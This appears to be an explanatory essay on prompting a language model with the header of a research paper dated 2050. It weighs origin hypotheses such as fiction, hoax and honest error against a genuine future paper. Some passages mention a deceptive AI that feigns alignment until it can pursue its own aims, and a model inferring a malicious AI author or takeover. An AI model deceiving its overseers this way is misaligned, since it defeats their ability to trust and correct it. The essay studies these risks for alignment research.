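# Conditioning a language model on a future research paper: competing hypotheses about who wrote it

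## The thought experiment and the kind of model it assumes

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and it can continue any opening by drawing one word after another from those probabilities. Conditioning a model on a future research paper means giving it an opening that consists of the title, author, venue and date of a paper nobody has written yet. Here is an invented example.

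> **A Sufficient Condition for Honesty in Trained Networks**
> Ruta Tamminen
> *Journal of Machine Learning Research*
> 14 March 2050

The journal is real, but the author and the paper are invented. How a model that predicts text well continues these four lines depends on where it infers they came from. If they head a real article from 2050, the rest is by someone with decades more science to build on. If they open a short story, the rest is a present-day writer's idea of such an article, which only has to sound right.

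### Where the idea comes from

The thought experiment comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. It appealed to people in the field because, if a model could predict text that does not exist yet, they could read future research now. *Conditioning Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) gives an elaborate version. Its prompt describes a world that bans research on machine-learning capabilities in the year 2000, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances and spends 2% of GDP on alignment. In the year 4000, researchers in that world produce a textbook with proofs that its methods work. Machines and people spend another century checking it, and the prompt ends where the textbook's contents should begin.

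Others in the same year discussed a simpler request, for a blog post dated 2050 by one named alignment researcher. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss the idea most fully, in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Their example is to ask what will appear in 2050 on the Alignment Forum, a site where alignment researchers publish. They thought the approach was promising and spent much of the paper on how it could go wrong, starting with the possibility that the model would not predict the future at all.

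### The predictor and its camera

The thought experiment assumes a predictor, a model understood as estimating which text would appear, given the text so far. To specify where the text would appear, Hubinger and colleagues use an idea from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an earlier report by Christiano and others about a model that predicts what sensors will record. In that report's example, a camera films a diamond in a vault. A thief can take the diamond and put a screen in front of the lens so that the footage looks the same. A model that only predicts footage therefore gives the same output whether or not the diamond is still there.

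For a language model, the camera is the procedure that collects its training data. People write, some of their writing reaches the internet, software scrapes and filters part of it, and a last step splits the result into the words and word fragments on which the model trains. The predictor estimates the output of this procedure, so given the Tamminen header, it estimates what the procedure would record next in a document that starts with those four lines. An idea that Tamminen kept only in a notebook no scraper could reach would not be part of that output, so no prompt will retrieve it.

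Predicting the camera's output well requires a model of both the world and the camera, because anything in the world might affect what the camera records. Hubinger and colleagues picture a network of hidden states, each representing some aspect of the world, from which the predictor works out the most likely observations. One hidden state is time. Because a training corpus mixes texts from many dates, unlike a security camera, which delivers its frames in order, the predictor also has to estimate when a text was collected. The date in the header is evidence of this, but it may be weak evidence if the predictor expects the camera to stop recording at the training cutoff, the date after which no text entered the training data.

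Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that a capable model would use the simpler method of imitating one author at a time and leaving out the rest of the world, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. Tamminen's introduction, for example, would cite colleagues, answer rivals and take for granted whatever her field settled in the 2040s. The researchers expect the detail to decrease with distance, from a close model of the author's immediate environment to a rough one of remote parts of the world.

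### Conditioning runs from text back to causes

Conditioning on a text means fixing it and asking for the distribution of what follows. To do this, a predictor infers which states of the world would most probably have produced the text, then uses them to predict the next words. These causes precede the text, but later events can be evidence about earlier ones. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, finding buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow is strong evidence that the treasure was there yesterday.

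*Janus' GPT Wrangling*, a post on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, gives a more everyday example. GPT-3, an early large language model, is writing a story set in Victorian times and mistakenly has a character take out her cell phone. The model then has to continue a text that contains a cell phone, which raises the question of why a human author would have included one. According to Janus, the pseudonymous researcher whose experiments the post describes, stories in which the characters realise they are characters most often start with this kind of mistake.

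The cause a predictor infers for a text depends on the information it already has, and a predictor with more information about the world may have to infer a stranger cause when the text doesn't fit. Hubinger and colleagues imagine conditioning a model on the news that Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family. If the model has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, that explanation no longer works, and it might infer an earthquake instead.

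A prompt can fix only an observation. The user of the Tamminen header fixes the observation that this text exists. Whether the paper is real is a fact about the world, and the user can only supply text that makes it probable that it is. If developers attach metadata, such as a date and web address, to every training document, a user can also supply metadata from 2050. This may be much better evidence than a date typed under a title, but it is still only evidence, and somebody could have faked it or mislabelled the document.

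Jermyn gives his model a prompt in two parts, observations about the world and the beginning of a text. His examples show that it is hard to establish facts through the observations. In one, the observations state that a researcher called Alice has solved 47 open problems, and that three machine proof checkers and seven well-regarded humans have confirmed the solutions. Jermyn points out that Alice might have taken over the world and tampered with the checkers.

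### The mixture formula

Call each account of who produced the header, when and why, an origin hypothesis, and write $h$ for any one of them. If the hypotheses exclude one another and between them cover every case, probability theory gives

$$P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{header}) = \sum_h P(h \mid \text{header}) \times P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{header}, h)$$

The left side is the predictor's output, the probability of a given continuation after this header. On the right, $P(h \mid \text{header})$ is the weight of a hypothesis, the probability of that origin given the header. The other factor is the probability of the continuation if that origin were certain. By Bayes' rule, the weight is proportional to $P(h) \times P(\text{header} \mid h)$, where $P(h)$ is the share of texts of that origin in what the camera records and $P(\text{header} \mid h)$ is the chance that such a text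 would open with these four lines.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the predictor gives fiction a weight of 0.6, a genuine paper 0.1 and everything else 0.3. Suppose also that the text continues with a formal definition and a theorem with probability 0.05 in fiction, 0.7 in a genuine paper and 0.2 in the rest. The overall probability of this continuation is 0.03 + 0.07 + 0.06 = 0.16, or about one run in six. When it occurs, the predictor conditions on it, and the weight of a genuine paper rises to 0.07 / 0.16, or 44%, while that of fiction drops to 19%. A single run therefore tends to settle into one kind of document as it continues, so many runs are needed to see the mixture.

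Picking the single most probable continuation instead of sampling can be very misleading. Suppose fiction and a genuine paper are equally likely, but there is only one plausible story and a thousand equally plausible papers. The story then has probability 0.5 and each paper has probability 0.0005, so this method always picks the story.

A predictor is well calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies in the camera's output, so that continuations it gives a 20% chance follow about one time in five. Calibration of the weights it puts on hypotheses about a document's origin would mean that, among headers it gives a 20% chance of being fiction, about a fifth open a piece of fiction. Training tests only the first kind of calibration, because documents come with continuations but seldom with a reliable record of their origin. Two models could agree on every continuation in the training data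 and still divide the weight differently for a header unlike anything in it. For text that really comes from 2050, there are no frequencies yet to check against. Even a perfectly calibrated predictor might not give a useful answer, since it might give the genuine paper a weight of one in a million and write a short story instead.

### Six origin hypotheses

Jermyn made a similar list of hypotheses for Alice. One of his prompts describes her as the world's best alignment researcher and shows her doing well on a set of research tasks. The text fits Aligned Alice, who is what she appears to be; Deceptive Alice, an AI with its own aims that plays along until it can act on them; and Confused Alice, an overconfident human who happened to succeed at the tasks. More hypotheses fit a paper header, and most of them appear in Hubinger and colleagues' catalogue of difficulties.

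| Origin hypothesis | Who wrote it | When | Why the text exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine human paper | a human researcher | 2050, as dated | to report a result, which is sound |
| Fiction | a human or an AI | any time | to be read as part of an invented world |
| Hoax or parody | a human (for parody, also an AI) | any time | to fool or amuse readers by imitating a real paper |
| Honest error | a human | any time | to report a result in earnest, with the header or the result wrong by accident |
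| Prompt | a human or an AI | whenever someone is using a model | to make a model write the rest |
| AI-written paper | an AI | any time | to be taken as research, sound or not |

The table combines the question of when and why someone wrote the text with the question of whether that author was a human or an AI. Answering the first doesn't settle the second, since either could have written a paper really published in 2050 or a short story posted last year. But the answers can be related. A commenter on Jermyn's follow-up post, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, worried that if a prompt places future research in the past, the most likely explanation would be that a malicious AI wrote it. A similar worry about dates far in the future is that text under a human researcher's name would be a prediction of what a future AI would write while posing as that researcher.

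Because the questions are separate, some texts could fall under two headings, and the formula would then count them twice. Sorting texts in a fixed order prevents this. A text that is not offered as research is sorted by its purpose, whoever wrote it, so AI-written fiction counts as fiction and a prompt composed by an AI counts as a prompt. If a text is offered as research, it is sorted first by whether an AI or a human wrote it. Anything by an AI counts as an AI-written paper, even if it is meant to deceive, and human work is divided into genuine papers, honest errors and hoaxes. A sound article from 2005 with two digits of its year swapped counts as an honest error, as does a paper truly from 2050 with a broken proof. A small remainder category covers things like dummy entries in citation software, so that the weights sum to one.

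The counterfactual present is a world no later than the training cutoff in which the observed text nevertheless exists. It is not a seventh hypothesis. Fiction, parody, a misprinted year or a prompt could each fairly easily explain the Tamminen header in such a world, but a genuine paper from 2050 could not exist there.

### How literally to take this

Hubinger and colleagues offer the network of hidden states and the backward inference as ways of thinking about how a predictor might generalise. They do not claim that either is the actual mechanism or that a language model contains a list of weighted hypotheses, and nobody has shown that it contains one. Their paper opens by listing other things a language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator with a repertoire of humans, and a deceptive agent seeking power. They claimed only that "predictor" was a plausible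 description of models of the time.

A co-author was similarly cautious about a year later in *The Case for Predictive Models*. Training rewards accurate prediction, but this does not establish that the trained model predicts from an understanding of the world. It might instead react by something closer to instinct, in which case it would generalise less well. A reader of Jermyn's post asked why a model would simulate anything to answer a hard question, given that AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold.

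The formula still partly applies if the model is a collection of heuristics. It constrains the model's output probabilities, and a program could match those without any internal step that computes a weight. But a collection of heuristics might not match them far from the training data, and a header from 2050 is far from that data. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a companion post from July 2022, describes the distribution behind a training corpus as representing, in theory, the world as it is now.

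The argument so far fits a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Developers usually then fine-tune it into an assistant, the kind of system most people use. They often do this by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of the model's answers to guide its training. An assistant that receives the Tamminen header may reply that it cannot find the paper. That reply makes no sense as the next line of a journal article, so one has to treat the whole conversation as the document to fit the reply into the formula.

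Hubinger and colleagues think many fine-tuned models may still be predictors, with fine-tuning as another way to condition them, for instance when the training penalises drift from the base model's distribution. They are unsure whether this holds for fine-tuning with human feedback, and they acknowledge that their GPT-3.5 samples are harder to interpret because those models were fine-tuned. In the discussion under *The Case for Predictive Models*, a critic who called their safety proposal extremely dubious still thought it worth exploring whether models generalise roughly as predictors would, even after reinforcement learning.

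## Genuine text from the future

The Tamminen header comes from a genuine paper only if a human wrote the paper in about 2050, its result is sound, and it reached the model's data by ordinary collection, as a paper from 2015 would. Unusually, this requires that collection was still running in 2050. To allow for this without any text travelling back in time, the predictor has to treat its training documents as a sample from a collection that might continue, and the header as part of a later document.

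### Accepting the date and knowing the content

A model could give a genuine paper the right weight and still write the wrong continuation for it, or the reverse.

Even if a model is certain that the paper is genuine, it still has to work out what a paper from 2050 contains, using only text from before its cutoff. If the paper needs a new proof, the model has to produce one itself, and if it can't, it will write something that looks like a proof. Readers also couldn't tell from the prose how uncertain the guess is. If the model assigns equal probability to 200 directions for the field, each run follows one of them and reports the results as flatly as a real paper would, although that direction had a probability of half a percent. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) ran a simpler test on models trained only on text from before a fixed year, and none of them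 correctly predicted a president or major event from after it.

Conversely, a model that forecasts well might write an accurate essay, dated today, about alignment research in 2050, but still continue a header dated 2050 as a short story.

### The case for the hypothesis

The argument that a predictor should take the header seriously needs four premises, most of which appear in the discussion by Hubinger and colleagues:

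1. Training text comes from many dates, so the predictor has to estimate when each document was written.
2. The predictor is uncertain when collection stopped.
3. Developers often train a model further on data from after its original cutoff.
4. Writing and research change over time in ways that a predictor can extrapolate.

If all four hold, the predictor handles a document from after the cutoff the same way as any other. It infers the document's date and continues the text by extrapolating what the world would be like then.

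Language models can be trained on text from many dates. *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark for training models on successively newer text, contains 2.9 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of English web text from 114 crawls between May 2013 and July 2024. Some evidence suggests that models also represent a text's period internally. *Time Travel Engine* (2026) describes an experiment that shifted a model's internal state towards a chosen era. The model then tended to predict unseen text best when the chosen era matched the text's own. But the experiment tested only past eras, including that of Old English, which differs from modern English far more than the prose of 2050 probably will.

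It is harder to say how uncertain a model is about when data collection ended. Hubinger and colleagues presume that there must be some uncertainty. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured something close to it in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They gave 13 base models prompts of the form "In [year] there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb with that of a present or future one. The past tense was more likely for early years. The first year for which it was no longer more likely was, on average, within about ten months of the end of the model's training data. These models therefore estimate the present date fairly accurately, which leaves less room for the uncertainty that the argument needs. However, a model could place the present in 2023 and still allow for some documents from 2024, so its estimate of the present is not quite an estimate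 of when collection stopped.

Training on later data is common enough that a predictor might account for it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model trained on data from 2021 and then fine-tuned on data from 2022. Van Adrichem and colleagues observed the effect of a similar change in two OLMo2 models, whose base training has two stages with different data. The year at which the verb changed tense moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Counts of years and verb tenses in the training data shifted in the same direction.

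Models adjust to newer data once they have trained on it, but that doesn't show that they anticipate it beforehand. A model trained in two or three stages has had little opportunity to learn that each new stage tends to bring later text. Even if it did learn this, the steps between stages would be a year or two, not 25.

### A strict end date and the counterfactual present

Hubinger and colleagues raise two objections to the argument. One is that the model may learn a camera with a strict end date. A genuine paper from 2050 then has a prior probability of zero, which no amount of detail in the prompt can raise. Some developers want a strict end date because they use models to test forecasts on past events and must keep later information out. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) and *DatedGPT* (2026) present series of models with fixed cutoffs for this reason.

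The other objection applies even without a strict end date. The predictor may assign a higher probability to somebody having produced the text before the cutoff than to a text from the future having entered its data. It then continues the text as if it were written in a counterfactual present. For instance, a full solution to the alignment problem is very unlikely to appear today, but the predictor could still assign this a higher probability than a document from 2050 being in the corpus.

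The comparison comes down to three quantities. Let $q$ be the probability that collection continues until the date in the header. Let $g$ be the rate at which genuine papers with such a header would occur among the recorded documents if it does, and $f$ the rate at which texts from before the cutoff carry such a header. Then, approximately,

$$\frac{P(\text{genuine paper} \mid \text{header})}{P(\text{counterfactual present} \mid \text{header})} = \frac{q \times g}{f}$$

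A strict end date sets $q$ to zero. Otherwise, the result depends on whether genuine papers would be common enough, if collection continued, to offset the low probability that it did.

Hubinger and colleagues' best guess in 2023 was that models at the time mostly simulated counterfactual presents. Their evidence was anecdotal. For example, GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the actual present even when they explicitly asked for a text from a future date.

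A model that always assumes such a paper was written in the present is less useful, because it can only predict work that somebody could plausibly produce now. Even if the model could do better research than any living person, no prompt would elicit that research if nobody in the predicted world could do it. The model might also be more dangerous. If a text is almost impossible in the present, the model may infer a strange cause for it, such as a malicious AI that has deceived everyone. Hubinger and colleagues mention a milder possibility, that the model infers a present in which the whole field is further ahead. They also suggest removing from the training data whatever makes the text implausible, though this fails if the model learns to predict the filter.

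The paper doesn't conclude that developers should try to make models predict the future. The actual world of 2050 may contain powerful AIs whose output nobody should read, and the paper takes no position on which kind of prediction is better.

### Three headers with different dates

The strength of the objections depends on how far the date lies beyond the cutoff. Journals often post articles online before the date printed on the issue, so a scraper could have copied an article before the cutoff even if its issue is dated two months later. Such an article is genuine and already exists in the present, so neither objection applies, and the predictor should continue it like any other article.

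A paper dated a year after the cutoff can be genuine only if data collection continued or there was a later round of training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor gives this a probability of 5%, and that genuine papers with such a date would then make up 1,000 of every million documents. Suppose also that 5 in every million are older texts that carry the date through a misprint or for some other reason. The odds are then 0.05 × 1,000 to 5, or 10 to 1 in favour of a genuine paper. A wrong answer would also matter little, because most research a year later resembles research now.

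For the header dated 2050, suppose the probability that collection continues that long is one in 100,000. Suppose also that the rate of genuine papers stays at 1,000 per million and that older texts with such a header, which some people think are nearly all fiction, occur once per million. The odds are then 100 to 1 against a genuine paper. The rival texts are five times rarer than in the previous case, but the probability that collection continued is 5,000 times smaller.

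A date in the prompt may also affect some parts of a model's output but not others. van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small OLMo2 model with an instruction that named the current year, then replaced the year with each of 351 target years between 1900 and 2250. When asked for the current year, the model gave the target year 94.6% of the time. But the year at which its verbs changed tense matched the target in only 1.7% of cases and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Among the other models, Qwen3.5-27B had the best result, at 53.3%. These were assistants following an instruction, so a base model continuing a document might behave differently. Still, the result suggests that a model can repeat a date from the prompt while writing as if it were still in the period of its training data.

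### Training in time order

Hubinger and colleagues think it quite likely that developers could train models to predict the future even if models don't do so by default. One method is to train on the data in chronological order. Throughout training, the model then has to predict later text after seeing only earlier text, as with the security camera, so predicting text from just after the cutoff is the same kind of task.

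If the training data are in fine-grained chronological order, each prediction reaches only slightly beyond what the model has already seen. Leaving large gaps makes the predictions reach further, but it also leaves few examples to learn from. A corpus covering 2000 to 2025 contains only one 25-year interval, and a model that had seen only text from 2000 would be poorly equipped to learn from it.

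Experiments by Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, point to another difficulty. They generated biographies of 25,000 invented people (more for the larger models), with facts such as employer and university that could change between 2000 and 2024. They trained models of 110 to 682 million parameters on the same records in either chronological or shuffled order. Some versions of the records began with the year. Models trained in chronological order did well on the most recent period but quickly forgot earlier ones, while those trained in shuffled order did well on all periods.

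Chronological order also made the year almost useless for prediction. Zhao and Zhu measured its value as the difference between the lowest loss (prediction error) achievable without the year and the lowest achievable with it, over a run of consecutive records:

$$R = L_{\text{without year}} - L_{\text{with year}} = \text{MI}(V; Y \mid F)$$

Here $F$ is the fact, such as one person's employer, $V$ is its value and $Y$ is the year. The right side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the year reduces uncertainty about the value of a given fact. $R$ was close to zero when the records were in chronological order, because people seldom change jobs between neighbouring records and the model can repeat the latest employer. When the records are shuffled, those from different years are next to each other, so the model needs the year to tell them apart.

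Hubinger and colleagues also propose labeling documents with their dates, but a model trained in time order may learn to make little use of such labels, so the two methods could work against each other. The biographies are much simpler than real text, though, and real trends might make the date more useful to a model. The chronological models also needed 27% to 58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact. This makes them easier to keep up to date, but it doesn't show that they can better predict text they haven't seen.

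Another way to build time into a model is to train separate parts on separate periods. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained one model on each two-year slice of a corpus from 2013 to 2024. For a question with a given date, their system combines only the models whose training periods end by that date. One version made up to 15% fewer errors caused by using later knowledge. For a question dated 2050, the system combines all the models, so the answer comes from a mixture of past periods.

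### Labels for date and source

A metadata label dating a document to 2050 is better evidence that it was written then than a date typed under the title. If the labels in the training data are generally accurate, a short story written in 2022 and set in 2050 is labeled 2022. The remaining alternative explanation for a 2050 label is that the document was mislabeled.

In the invented example, this changes $f$. If one document in a billion wrongly carries a label from 2050, the odds move from 100 to 1 against a genuine paper to 10 to 1 in favour. If one in a million does, the label adds no evidence beyond the date typed under the title. It also adds none if the model has learned a strict end date, which is a real possibility because every correct label it has seen is from before the cutoff.

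Accurate labels are therefore very important. Taking the date from the page itself is risky, because the invented date of a short story would be copied into the label. *SciTBERT* (2026), a series of yearly models for scientific text, instead dates each document by the latest time somebody could have produced it. Under this rule, a page collected in 2024 cannot get a label from 2050, though an old text may get a date that is too late.

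Hubinger and colleagues recommend that developers commit in advance to keeping the labels in the training data genuine, and make this as obvious to the model as possible. Otherwise the model may treat a label with a future date as a deliberate trick. Users could still put false labels in their prompts, as long as these never enter the training data, because ideally the model learns only how those data were collected. They also suggest inserting the labels at random points in the text, so that a developer could start a label in the middle of a document and see which date the model predicts for the document.

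*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) cites several earlier methods for training with dates, including one by Dhingra and others from 2022 that added timestamps when training a model to fill in missing words. Several recent experiments have labeled documents with their source, mainly to make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the web domain precedes each document for the first 90% of training, and the last 10% uses plain text so that the model also works without labels. The model is not trained to predict the labels themselves, so a developer could not expect it to be good at inferring where a text comes from in the way that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

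*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model trained on text labelled by content type, language, domain and source. At first, the model is also trained to predict the labels. Such labels could help distinguish a paper from a short story, but not a paper written in 2020 from one written in 2050.

The benefit seems to depend on how specific the labels are. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that a model trained with fine-grained labels on 60 billion tokens matched the performance of standard training on 100 billion. Coarse labels made no noticeable difference, and combining two useful kinds of label brought no further gain. Models evidently use fine-grained labels, but the experiment did not test whether they would also use a value outside the range they were trained on.

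Training with labels can also make a model perform worse when the label is missing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested models on artificial languages with hidden properties that a label revealed. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring these properties from a short unlabeled prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. The Tamminen header is only four lines long, so if it had no label, such a model might guess its origin less accurately than an ordinary model would.

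### How well models extrapolate

If labels or time-ordered training did lead a model to treat the date as genuine, the quality of the paper would depend on how well the model extrapolates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that models do worse on text from after their training period, that making them larger does not fix this by itself, and that further training on newer text recovers only part of the lost performance.

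Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, tried to predict future text directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on 37,816 abstracts of language-processing papers from 2003 to 2019, then used abstracts from 2020 to adjust the method and abstracts from 2021 to test it. Their best version tracks how the use of each word changes from year to year, predicts the next change and raises or lowers the word's score accordingly. Another component sets how much weight this adjustment gets at each point in the sentence.

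They measured perplexity on content words, leaving out words like "the". A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. The best version scored 82.43, against 102.03 for ordinary fine-tuning on all the years. Ordinary fine-tuning on just the last three years scored 92.06, so about half of the improvement required no extrapolation. Without the component that decides when to apply the adjustment, the score was 102.11, no better than ordinary fine-tuning on all the years.

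Researchers in the field also rated 100 generated abstracts per method without being told which method had produced them. They judged the topic new in 33% of the abstracts from the best version and 8% of those from ordinary fine-tuning on all years, and the proposed research method new in 50% and 25%. But Li and Flanigan explain that "new" here only means closer to later abstracts, and that the model cannot produce a topic or method it never saw in training. A system like this might detect that a technique is becoming popular, but it could not invent the technique, as writing a useful paper from 2050 would require.

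In *Time-R1*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter model to reason about time. The model first learned to date and order events from *New York Times* articles published between 2016 and 2023. It was then trained to predict the month of later events from a headline and summary, using real news up to July 2024 and artificial news for the following seven months. On real news from those seven months, it scored 0.7780, compared with 0.7503 for the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and 0.6036 for the model it started from.

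That score is less impressive than it looks. An answer that is $m$ months off scores $e^{-0.1m}$, plus up to 0.1 for correct formatting. A program that always answered November 2024 would never be more than three months off, so it would score at least 0.84 and beat every model in the comparison. Choosing that answer requires knowing which seven months the test covered, but Liu and colleagues had trained their model on artificial news from those same months.

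In the last part of the study, the model wrote news items for a given future month without training on this task. This is the closest of these experiments to continuing a header with a future date. Liu and colleagues compared each item with the most similar real one from the same month. The average similarity was 48.90%, compared with 48.81% for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, and 47.66% for the model they started from. These differences are so small that the measure may mostly reflect how much news items resemble one another in any month.

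## Fiction, hoax and honest error

If the Tamminen header doesn't come from a sound paper of 2050, a human may still have written it, and the remaining explanations differ in what that person intended. A fiction writer doesn't ask readers to believe that the paper is real. A hoaxer knows that the paper or its results are fake but wants readers to believe them. An author who makes an honest error believes the claim and wants readers to believe it too. Researchers who make up data to advance their careers count as hoaxers here, because they also want readers to believe something they know is false.

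Parody lies between fiction and hoax. A parodist imitates a real paper closely enough to fool a reader for a moment, but wants the reader to see through it. If nobody does, the parody has the same effect as a hoax.

Honest error is an easy hypothesis to overlook, because a sincere author's paper looks genuine until somebody checks the result. Jermyn's list includes this case as Confused Alice, who is overconfident. She isn't lying or playing a role, so a user who searched her answers for signs of deception or storytelling would find none, even though her research is bad.

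### How each would continue the header

If the header opens a story, the text may drop the article format after a line or two and describe Tamminen reading the referees' reports in the kitchen. It may instead keep the format to the end, with citations of invented colleagues and a footnote about the disaster that made the work urgent. Either way, the method will probably stay vague, because the plot only requires that the condition works, and a writer who could prove a real one would have published it as research. The model is then imitating a present-day writer who doesn't know what happens in the decades before the paper's date.

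A parody keeps the format of a research paper but makes the content absurd. *Do Papers with Titles Ending in a Question Mark Usually Have the Answer "No"?* (Stern and Grefenstette, 2026) lists the Institute for Interrogative Astrophysics as its affiliation and has a one-word abstract, "Yes." Its keywords identify it as an April Fools' joke. A parody under Tamminen's name might define honesty very formally and then prove that an unplugged network is honest.

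A hoax has to survive at least a quick reading, so its author concentrates on making it look credible. The continuation would have sensible definitions, real references and neat tables, but the decisive steps would be missing or would depend on data that nobody else can get. The date counts against this hypothesis, because someone who wants today's readers to believe a paper has no reason to date it 2050. The header fits a hoax only if the hoaxer is writing in about 2050 or wants to pass the text off as something stranger, such as a leak from the future. It fits a parody much better, because an impossible date helps readers get the joke.

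If an honest author typed 2050 instead of 2020, the continuation is an ordinary article from 2020, which may be sound but contains nothing from the future. If the error is in the result instead, the continuation is a confident argument with a flaw. The author hasn't noticed the flaw, so the tone doesn't reveal it.

The low probability that collection continued until 2050 reduces the probability of a flawed paper from that year and of a sound one by the same factor, so it doesn't change the odds between them. Those odds depend only on how often papers with such a header turn out to be right.

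### The case for fiction

The best argument for fiction comes from the training data. Text in the data dated 2040 or later was almost always fiction, a forecast or a typing error, because nobody could have written a genuine paper from those years before the cutoff. Training therefore rewards a model for predicting these kinds of text after such a date, and never a real paper from the future. One commenter in an online discussion argued that a model which generalised well from its data might treat anything presented as coming from the future as fiction. Hubinger and colleagues weakly believed that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future this way, after asking a version of it to judge whether newspaper excerpts were authentic.

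The same commenter also supplied a counter-argument, which is that training exerts little pressure on rare cases. The cost of a bad prediction can be measured in bits, where halving the probability of what actually comes next costs one bit. Suppose a model gives probability $p$ to a genuine paper and the text turns out to be something else. Compared with a model that had ruled out a genuine paper, it loses

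$$-\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}$$

With even odds, $p$ is 0.5 and the loss is one bit. When $p$ is 0.1, the loss is about 0.15 bits. The model incurs this loss roughly once per document, because the next few sentences usually show what kind of text it is.

Suppose that a corpus of ten trillion tokens contains 10,000 headers with such dates, and that the model's average loss is two bits per token. Giving even odds to a genuine paper every time would add 10,000 bits to a total loss of 20 trillion bits, or one part in two billion. These numbers are invented, but the real proportion is probably also tiny.

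The counter-argument weakens the case for fiction without making a genuine paper any more likely. If training hardly penalises either reading, the model's choice depends on patterns it has learned from more common texts, and these conflict. A text that opens with a journal header is nearly always a journal article, but a text with an impossible date is usually made up. A model could follow both patterns by writing an invented article in perfect journal format, which a user might struggle to tell from an attempt at real research.

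Weak training pressure also limits how well a language model could write the genuine paper. The commenter pointed out that elaborate long-range models of the world would help predict almost nothing in the training data, so training does little to develop them.

### Can fiction reach another world?

Fiction might still be useful if it gave access to research from a world other than ours. Alignment researchers argued about this in the comments on a post about getting models to imitate them. The post's author had written that a prompt cannot take a model to a counterfactual world. A commenter objected that models can train on plenty of fiction set in counterfactual worlds. The author replied that people in our world wrote all of it. The user wants the text that somebody in a safer world would write in 2050, and a novelist living now doesn't know what that is.

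The commenter then described two ways a model could interpret a request for a researcher's post from 2050. It could treat the post as part of a story and follow the conventions of plot, or treat it as real and extrapolate current trends. Users can't set this interpretation directly, but the commenter believed that enough prompting would come close to setting it.

By the end, they disagreed about less. The author accepted that a model might extrapolate to a real post from 2050, since the training data cover many years. But all the data come from one world. If that world is heading for an AI takeover, the data contain no examples of what people write in worlds that are not, so a model can't learn the difference. The author allowed one exception, a prompt containing a program that simulates researchers in a safe environment, but nobody could write that program without first solving the problem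 of how to simulate them.

The author's distinction seems right, and it is a problem for Jermyn's prompt about a world that banned capabilities research in 2000. A model's training data shows how research changes over time, but it covers different histories only through stories and speculation. Tamminen's header avoids this problem because it specifies only a later date.

### How common false claims are

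The weights on error, hoax and parody depend partly on how often people write such texts. The best count of false claims concerns P versus NP, the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Gerhard Woeginger's list of attempts to settle it, *The P-versus-NP page*, starts with work from 1986 and held 116 claims at its last update in September 2016, according to *Our thoughts on PNP* (2020). Some of these claims are that P equals NP and others that it doesn't, so many must be wrong.

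Woeginger notes that only one paper mentioned in the list has appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, been thoroughly checked by experts and won general acceptance. That paper shows only that one approach to the problem will never work. If the 116 claims were independent attempts, the lack of any success would suggest that fewer than about one in forty is right. But a famous problem with a large prize attracts unusually many hopeful attempts, so the error rate in ordinary journal articles must be much lower.

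Most authors on Woeginger's list appear to have believed their results. One withdrew a paper after a counterexample turned up. Another posted "A polynomial-time algorithm" in November 2005 and within ten days had changed the last word to "heuristic", a much weaker claim. But the list also includes an argument from 2003 that is probably a joke. According to this argument, if P equalled NP, computer scientists could find a proof of this as easily as they could check one, and since they haven't found one, P does not equal NP. Woeginger labels it "Not equal", like the serious attempts.

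*Debunking proofs* (2009), a post on a computational complexity blog, gives an example of such a flaw. The blogger had received a reasonably well-written paper whose author thought he might have proved that P does not equal NP. Its argument concerned Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once. The blogger replied that everything in it applied equally to Eulerian cycles, which use every connection once. Computers can find those quickly, so the argument could not show that Hamiltonian cycles are hard to find. A reader could follow each step and miss this, because seeing the problem requires trying the argument on a different case.

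The blogger had mostly given up checking such papers because it takes time and leads to arguments with their authors. If experts ignore most wrong proofs, many of them enter the training data without a refutation, and any refutation is usually in a different document. A model that accurately continues a flawed paper will therefore not correct it.

Hoaxes are harder to count. Some come from SCIgen, a program that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote in 2005 to generate nonsensical computer-science papers. They wanted to prove that many conferences accepted papers without proper review, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. Others later used the program to get publications. SCIgen assembles sentences from a fixed grammar, so it makes more sense to treat the person who submits the paper as the hoaxer than to treat the program as an AI author.

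Publishers withdrew more than 120 SCIgen papers in 2014. A systematic search published in 2021, *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, found 243 from 19 publishers and estimated their frequency at 75 per million papers in information and computing sciences. Publishers had retracted 12 of the 243 and silently removed 34. The other 197 were still available without a warning. Hoaxes must be more common than this, since the search looked only for the output of a single crude program. But these papers were meant to pass as current work, so their frequency is a poor guide to how many hoaxes carry a date of 2050.

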